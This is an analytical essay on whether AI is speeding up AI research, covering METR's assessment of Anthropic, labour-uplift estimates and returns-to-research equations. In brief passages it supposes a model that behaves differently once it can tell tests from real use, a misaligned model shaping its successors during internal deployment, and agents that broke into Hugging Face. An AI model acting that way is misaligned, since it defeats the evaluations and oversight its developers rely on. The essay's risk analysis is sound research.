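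Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would make each new model a larger jump, so that society would never experience the models in between. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. At the old pace, each model is six months of progress ahead of the last. At three times that pace, each is ahead by what used to be eighteen months of progress, and the company skips two models it would once have released.

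The company might instead release models three times as often. The steps would stay the same size, but people would have two months with each model instead of six. Some harms show up within days, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Others take longer, such as a gradual change in how teenagers use chatbots for company. People could still learn about the quick harms between releases, but they would lose much of the chance to learn about the slow ones.

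Which of these happens depends partly on training. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a company can train a new model from scratch. But developers can also keep improving a finished model in smaller steps. Companies use their newest models internally first, so if one skipped a few public releases, outsiders would see a leap where the company had seen gradual progress.

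Ord writes that larger jumps would remove any opportunity to learn from the ill effects of intermediate models. That is too strong for a threefold speed-up, which would remove only some of the intermediate models. It also assumes that lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. If a dangerous behaviour appears only above a certain level of ability, such as the ability to tell a test from real use, watching weaker models would not reveal it. Where the lessons apply, a developer could recover most of them by testing versions from partway through training and widening access in stages. The evidence for this argument is weaker than for the one about calendar time, since it shows that people learn from deployed systems but not how much they would lose by skipping some.

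### A short lead that becomes a large gap

If one AI company is three months ahead of another, it leads by three months' worth of progress. If both start progressing five times as fast and the follower stays three months behind, the lead grows to what would have been fifteen months' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower still reaches each level of ability three months after the leader, but the gap in ability between their models at any given moment is much larger.

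The gap grows even faster if the follower can't speed up, which could happen if the speed-up came from a model that the leader kept to itself. If the leader then moved at five times the old pace, a three-month lead would become fifteen months' worth of progress at the old pace after one quarter, and fifty-one after a year.

A large gap in ability matters if it turns into power over other people. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, whether between states or between branches of a government, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everybody else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace. A few people with secret access to the best models might use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate, so fewer people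 could stop it by refusing.

Several things could prevent this, including followers catching up by copying. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and conclude that no country or company could keep a dangerous ability to itself for long. But if progress were five times faster, a four-month gap would represent as much progress as twenty months did at the old pace. Theft could shrink the gap further. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. That would weaken a monopoly but also give more people access to a dangerous system.

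Even a very large gap in AI capability may not be decisive. A better model doesn't give a government more ships or a company more factories, and in some fields the defender has the advantage however capable the attacker is. A lead of fifteen months' worth of progress might be enough to win a contest in hacking but make little difference in a land war.

### Whether ability turns into power

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most sustained case that faster progress in the laboratory need not mean faster change outside it. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to the industrial revolution in scale, but argues that such technologies change the world slowly because people have to do a great deal of work before an invention has its effects.

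Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference, describes four stages in the adoption of AI. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users work out how to use the products, and finally whole organisations change to suit the technology. This last stage takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The benefits came only after they had reorganised their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took about forty years.

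Better models don't remove delays of this kind. A new cancer treatment may need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, however quickly an AI designed it. Firms also need systems they can rely on. Narayanan's group measured AI agents released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically. Their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that the bottlenecks to superintelligence are outside the laboratory, and that no country will win the economic rewards just by reaching some level of ability first.

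This is a good answer to anyone who expects rapid self-improvement to put most people out of work within a year or make one country rich overnight. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Very capable systems might do some of the reorganising themselves, but clinical trials would still take years to show whether a drug works.

The argument that organizations adopt AI slowly is weaker against the ways faster AI progress could lead to catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use a new hacking tool without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. Their case on misuse rests instead on the claim that defenders can keep the advantage if society invests in withstanding attacks, and they think governments have so far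 done too little of this.

The argument has a second gap. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would still be true of AI that improves itself. But AI companies deploy their models internally, to do research, before anyone else can use them. These companies are about the fastest adopters possible, since they know the product, own the computers and gain the most from it. A misaligned model that shapes its successors would do so during this internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also working inside OpenAI, and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan's concession about closed loops fits internal deployment better than the general rule about development and deployment does.

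So slow adoption protects jobs and economies much more than it protects against attackers or against an AI inside the company that made it. It also limits how quickly a leader in AI could dominate others by economic means, though not by hacking.

### Acceleration that stays narrow

Even a true intelligence explosion in AI research might leave most other AI abilities behind. Cunningham and colleagues explain this by distinguishing narrow capability, which is skill at AI research, from broad capability, which the wider economy depends on. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability helps to find still better algorithms. AI research can therefore keep accelerating however slowly broad capability improves.

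Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it. Suppose efficiency grows by 2% in one month, 4% in the next and 8% in the one after. If every 1% gain in efficiency always raised broad capability by 1%, broad capability would accelerate just as fast. But if the effect of each 1% gain fell from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, broad capability would grow by 2% every month, and users would see the same steady improvement as before even though research inside the company was accelerating rapidly.

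The effect could fall in this way because AI learns best where it can check its answers. A computer can try thousands of versions of a program and measure which runs fastest. Negotiations and diagnoses are much harder to score, and good data on them may be scarce. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will speed up checkable work, such as making models more efficient, without setting off explosive progress in general. It reports on the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites against self-improvement. That experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the results, so it is early evidence that agents lack judgement and can't show how long that will last.

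Cunningham and colleagues call their clean split a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and most kinds of programming, and progress there might eventually spill over into other work. Even spillover into research in general would not transform the economy immediately. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that R&D spending accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988.

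A narrow acceleration would be safer in some ways. An AI that was superhuman at programming but mediocre at persuasion could not easily talk officials into giving up power, and Chan and colleagues agree that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before the rest. But some dangerous abilities would be among the first to accelerate. One is hacking, which is easy to check because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Another is AI research, the narrow capability itself, which a misaligned model would use to influence its successor.

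Narrowness could also make it harder for safety research to keep up. Developers can easily measure whether a model solves more problems, but they have no simple test of whether it is honest when nobody is watching. If AI speeds up the work it can check, it may improve capabilities more than alignment. Anthropic's experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one is a partial counterexample. The agents made rapid progress on this safety problem because people had found a way to score it. How well safety research keeps up may depend on how many of its problems people can find ways to score.

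### How much speed each route needs

A threat that needs only a doubled or tripled pace of AI progress depends on much less than one that needs an intelligence explosion, which depends on claims that nobody has proved. The table represents an early stage of an explosion as ten times the old pace, and measures change by how long it would have taken at the old pace.

| Route | At two or three times the old pace | At ten times the old pace |
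|---|---|---|
| Safety work falls behind | An eleven-week assessment spans 22 to 33 weeks of change | It spans more than two years of change |
| A misaligned system shapes its successors | Possible at any pace once AI does enough of the research | As before, with much less time to inspect each model |
| Fewer weak models to learn from | Models six months apart differ by 12 to 18 months of progress | They differ by five years of progress |
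| A short lead becomes a large gap | A three-month lead is worth six to nine months | It is worth two and a half years |

Safety work can fall behind AI progress even without an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice the historical rate in late 2026, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, outside assessors and legislators already have a harder job than before. This makes accidents and misuse more likely, but a catastrophe would also require an AI able to do severe harm and a failure to contain it.

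Misaligned successors could also lead to catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, but only with far more automation than a doubled pace implies. People at Anthropic still choose the goals, and a company could double its pace with people in charge of every training run. The danger grows as people give up that control, even if the pace stays the same.

The faster AI progresses, the less chance people have to learn from weaker models. At two or three times the old pace, they would still work with some intermediate models and could correct some mistakes. Only something close to an intelligence explosion would take them from systems they understand to systems far beyond them in one or two steps.

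The argument about leads depends most heavily on an intelligence explosion. A lead of six or nine months would be a commercial advantage and perhaps a military one, but it is hard to see how it would let one company or state overpower all the others. However, Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to threaten or attack first. A government that expected an explosion might do so even if none was coming.

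## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Even doubling the pace of AI progress would strain safety work and legislation, so it matters whether any company has already done so. Companies publish many figures that seem relevant, but most of them don't measure the pace of progress.

The pace speed-up and the labour uplift are easy to confuse. The pace speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than in an earlier period. The labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The labour uplift is usually much larger, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

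### What the amount of code implies

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest evidence. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% in May 2026 shows who wrote the code but not how much time anyone saved. If checking a program takes an engineer as long as writing it would have, AI could write all the code without speeding anything up.

The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for labour uplift, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Kwa assumes that research needs two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and interpreting results. The simplest version of the model is

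output = code^*a* × other work^(1−*a*),

where *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *a* is one half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The estimated labour uplift depends little on how well extra code can substitute for thinking. Kwa argues that researchers would have changed how they spend their time, and that the eightfold figure already reflects the change. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers would cut their coding from half of their time to about a sixth, so AI must have made them about 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times the code. They would spend the saved time on thinking, and the labour uplift would be about 2.7. If extra code can largely replace thinking, researchers would spend about five-sixths of their time coding,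 AI need only have made them about five times as fast at it, and the uplift would be about 2.9.

The argument is much more sensitive to what the new code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 reduces it to about 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. If half of what remains is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the uplift falls to about 1.5. Kwa considers such code common but still thinks the uplift from coding agents was probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems plausible for the spring of 2026, but it depends on researchers writing code because it advances their research, not because it has become easy to write.

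### What researchers believe about their own work

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026 the median answer was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average was four times for Mythos, a more powerful model that followed within months. By October, staff put the figure at about twelve times for the company's best internal model, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The October answers came from informal Slack polls in which staff clicked on emoji.

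Outsiders who tried to correct for exaggeration got much lower numbers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the spring uplift at about 1.6, compared with the staff's average of four. Todd calculates that an uplift of 1.6 would raise the overall pace of AI progress by only about 20%.

People have good reasons to overestimate how much more productive AI makes them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that, with AI, colleagues now try some ideas they used to skip because implementing them took a day or two. But a researcher with time for only one experiment would have picked the most promising. If she can now run ten, the other nine are probably less valuable, so she has not become ten times as productive.

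METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how poorly people calibrate such answers. Nobody can tell how much of the sixfold rise, from two to twelve within a year, is real, because the polls differed in method and probably in who answered. Comparing them would cancel out an exaggeration only if it were constant across both polls.

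### Trials that compare work with and without AI

A controlled trial measures AI's effect directly instead of relying on people's estimates of it. Between February and June 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took about 20% longer with it.

Sceptics cited this result widely, and it remains the best evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but it describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that they could not trust the data. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,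 which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any single task had taken.

The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose five of ten developers work twice as fast with AI and the other five gain nothing. If the first five stay out of the trial because they refuse to give AI up, the trial will find no benefit. In its February progress report, METR (2026) therefore judged that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than its raw data suggest.

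Even a good trial would only partly measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. It times particular tasks, most of them programming, but the pace of progress also depends on which tasks people choose and how long they wait for results.

### Benchmark trends and their causes

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, measure progress directly. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many of them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI is speeding up AI research, the index should eventually rise faster.

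Epoch AI found that the best benchmark score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by scored trial and error. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to do much of their developers' research. Since benchmark progress has already nearly doubled in pace for reasons that had little to do with AI research assistants, a second doubling wouldn't prove that they caused it.

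It is also hard to tell the shape of a trend from a few data points. Epoch AI has tried fitting benchmark data with a straight line, a line with a bend, and several curves that steepen continuously. A bend suggests a one-time change, while a steepening curve is closer to what a feedback loop would produce. All three kinds of fit can look much alike over a year or two.

As models improve, tests also have too few tasks that are hard enough to measure them. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

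METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. They also tested judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from an Epoch AI test of innovation. These results are evidence against full automation, but are compatible with a large speed-up in which people supply the judgement.

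### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outsider needs to see a company's own records to find out why its models are improving faster. METR came close to having that access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is the strongest public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research, though the public can't see most of what supports it.

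METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected.

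Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR was unsure how far the gains extended to messier work, but some news coverage left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

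The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It reflects only how precisely METR knows each model's score, but the result also depends on how the index is built and which models are included. For example, the harder an analyst assumes the hardest tasks are compared with the rest, the larger the advance a model has made when it begins to solve them. Under different choices of this kind, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly anything to explain, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

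When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations, which are that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would undermine the doubling, because the speed-up is the current rate of progress divided by the earlier rate. If the index now rises by 29 points a year, a speed-up of 1.9 means that it used to rise by about 15. If it actually rose by 20, the speed-up is only 1.45.

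### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. This rules out the most obvious rival explanation, since bigger training runs would improve models even if AI did not help researchers. Other explanations remain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

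METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would then be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't reconstruct how METR reached it.

AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So even if the doubled pace is real, people were still doing or directing the most important work.

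Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful to a sceptic, because they would show whether research itself had sped up or scores had merely risen faster.

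METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Still, METR based its judgement on more than the index, and it did not lower its estimate to the bottom of its range after seeing the other evidence. That is some reason to take a figure near two more seriously than the public graph alone would justify.

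### A single jump or a lasting change

One large jump can make a trend line look as if the pace of progress has increased. Suppose that the index normally rises 15 points a year, and that one year Anthropic also introduces a new, much larger kind of model that adds 14 points at once. The index rises 29 points that year, nearly double the old rate, but only 15 the year after.

Mythos is the obvious candidate for such a jump. It appeared to bring six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, and Todd considered four explanations when it came out. First, the result could be a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Third, the model might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might have sped up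 Anthropic's researchers. Todd found the first two most likely and thought the labour uplift at the time was too small to explain the jump.

Results from later models make a single jump with no change in the rate of progress less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest such a jump at Mythos. But the unreleased models continued to improve quickly afterwards, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

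A one-time jump combined with a lasting speed-up remains plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, a speed-up well within METR's range. This is an informal exercise by an anonymous commenter, who had to guess which family one of the unnamed models belongs to.

Another objection accepts that the change is lasting but questions its cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company may have gotten the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. It seems odd to credit AI agents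 with Anthropic's acceleration when nobody credited them with OpenAI's.

This is the best of the rival readings, because it explains the timing and allows the acceleration to be real. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. But METR's 80% is a guess about October 2026, a year later. A new training method gives its largest gains early, so a company that has used it for a year needs another source of gains to keep up the pace, which could be cheaper research labour. Without the redacted evidence, a reader can't dismiss nostalgebraist's reading and might reasonably put AI's share well below 80%.

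### Google's different answer

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of making a better model. The report also found that AI was automating some components of that process while people remained involved.

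Less than two months later, by contrast, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models.

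Both statements may be true. AI could help with many components without yet shortening the whole process much, and "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense covers that kind of help. Things may also have changed since October. But the executive's remark includes no measurement, so it isn't strong enough to overturn that month's finding.

Google's finding does not refute METR's either, because the two concern different companies, and one may have got more out of its agents than the other. But Google's finding does show that not every leading company had doubled its pace by the autumn of 2026. This counts against the view that access to capable agents is enough by itself to speed up a laboratory.

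### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI really has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this labour uplift at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps.

Cotra treats a model's overall capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply 50 of 100 units of progress a year, and the total doubles to 200 while compute still supplies 50, better algorithms must supply 150, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the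 speed-up and AI's share in it.

The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need experimental compute as well as their own time, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5.

If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress takes a fourfold uplift in labour, and tripling it takes a ninefold uplift.

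Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The company used to make up for this by hiring, but it can't hire ten times faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the necessary uplift would be around ten after several months of rapid progress, but calls the figure very uncertain.

In Cotra's picture, an uplift of ten means it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants, who would get in one another's way and repeat one another's work.

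The answer depends heavily on the pace used as an input. The table shows the first two steps, assuming that algorithms have supplied half of progress. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Pace speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 could therefore mean anything from a modest improvement in working speed to a complete change in how research happens. The estimate also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. Tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 6 if labour had a weight of 0.6, and about 16 if it had a weight of 0.4. The calculation also implicitly assumes that the index rises in step with the combined effect of compute and algorithms. If Anthropic has improved specifically at the kinds of task in the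 index, the calculation exaggerates the uplift.

Cotra notes that ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation's range is so wide that many other answers would also have fit.

The same steps work in reverse. An uplift of four would double algorithmic progress and raise the overall pace to about 1.5 times. Anthropic's staff could therefore feel four times as productive in the spring of 2026 while the company correctly reported that its progress was well short of twice as fast. Kwa's figure of 2.8 would raise the pace to only about 1.3 times.

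### What the companies stand to gain

Newsroom America points out that Anthropic had just gone public when these findings appeared, and investors like to hear that a company is pulling ahead. The objection has some force because METR's data came from Anthropic, which also ran the benchmarks, kept the index and decided what the public could see.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The more modest public wording is hard to explain as an attempt to impress investors, but Anthropic had another interest, because a doubling would cross a threshold in its own safety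 policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning line.

Similar pressures may have affected Google. The company has a reason to understate acceleration in a safety report, where a finding of rapid acceleration would invite demands for stronger safeguards, while an executive explaining a fast run of product launches has a reason to overstate it. Readers therefore can't correct for commercial interest just by adjusting all the companies' numbers downward.

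METR also has possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how the company divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

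Mowshowitz, however, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because they found more acceleration than they expected, their findings are less likely to reflect what they hoped to see.

The redactions are the harder problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that they made METR's work more difficult to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That may well be true, but redactions would also hide the flaws in a weak case. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR examine the full evidence.

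## Working out whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI doubles a company's pace of progress, the gain might happen only once, as it might with a better microscope, and any further speed-up would have to come from more people and chips. But the faster research might also produce a better AI that speeds research up again, and so on, with the same staff and chips. A short equation from economics shows what determines which of these happens.

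### An equation for research that gets harder

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described how research effort turns into better technology. Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both apply Jones's equation to AI:

improvement in *A* per month = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate what others are doing. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the monthly improvement into a percentage growth rate:

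growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*.

If *β* is 0.5 and a team's size is fixed, the growth rate of its algorithms' efficiency will have halved by the time they are four times as efficient. For any *β* above zero, a fixed team slows down. In Jones's account, technology kept growing steadily only because the number of researchers kept growing too.

The equation changes once AI does the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour is now compute multiplied by efficiency. Writing *C* for compute and putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

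growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

Higher efficiency now supplies more researchers but also leaves them harder problems. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the effect of the extra researchers outweighs that of the harder problems, and growth speeds up even with a fixed number of chips. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if *λ* is smaller, growth slows. The condition for growth to speed up can also be written as *λ*/*β* > 1, where *λ*/*β* is the return to research, the percentage growth in efficiency that follows from 1% growth in research effort.

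This derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that better algorithms let models run, as well as train, on less compute. It also counts only the number of AI researchers, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the equation leaves out experiments, which need chips of their own, and this omission makes an explosion look more likely.

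The letter *r* means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A* before the division, 1 + *λ* − *β*, while others use it for the return, *λ*/*β*. Both pass 1 at the same moment, so the mix-up is easy to miss. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the return is 2. The ratio shows whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*.

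### How mild acceleration can be

We assume that *λ* is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

| *β* | Return to research | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 19 days | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 months | 30 months |
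| 0.6 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 14 months | 81 months |

With a return of 1.2, the loop is self-sustaining, but each doubling is only about 7% faster than the last. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after sixty months, but halfway there a doubling still takes about two months. So a company could cross the threshold without any sudden change. After its first three doublings, the company would be less than a month ahead of one growing at a steady rate, and less than three months ahead of one with a return of 0.75. No benchmark could reliably detect a difference that small.

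A return just above one is therefore far from the explosion Yudkowsky imagined, in which an AI pulls ahead within weeks. In this example, a thousandfold gain in well under two years requires a return of about two. But a return below one isn't harmless, because at a return of 0.75, efficiency still grows a thousandfold in under seven years with no new chips, provided AI can do all the work.

### Estimates of the return

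Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that ideas get harder to find in industries from farming to computer chips. They add that Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) found the same for software and AI algorithms. Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find in that field too.

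These findings all concern *β*. They show that it is above zero, so a fixed team slows down, but the loop depends on whether *β* is larger than *λ*. Chips show how different the two questions are. The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014 means that the industry needed eighteen times the effort to keep up the same pace. That is just over four doublings of effort. Meanwhile the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, or some twenty-one times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of output, a return of roughly five. Ideas in the field got much harder to find, and it would still have passed the test easily. (AI could not exploit this return as directly, because a better chip design adds no AI researchers until a factory has made the chips.)

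The same method works for algorithms. When growth is steady, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so there is no need to measure *λ* and *β* separately. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort triples every year, based on staff numbers at leading companies, which have grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. For efficiency, they use a 2024 estimate that it also triples every year, which gives a return of one.

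That puts AI research right on the threshold, but the result depends heavily on which estimate is used, and the same paper lists several others. One study of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) found that efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Another put progress across the whole training process at 3.5-fold a year, and a third, from February 2026, put it at tenfold. If effort triples every year, these figures imply returns of about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. At the lowest of these, the loop dies out quickly, while the highest produces something like the top row of the table.

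*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines how much this uncertainty matters. Its model separates two ways in which AI progress helps research. More capable AI can take over tasks from people, and more efficient AI gets more done per chip on the tasks it already has. In the model, if compute and human labour are fixed, research accelerates only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. If AI does nine tasks out of ten, making it ten times as efficient still leaves research waiting for the people who do the tenth. If AI takes over the tenth task but becomes no more efficient, the same number of chips has to cover more work.

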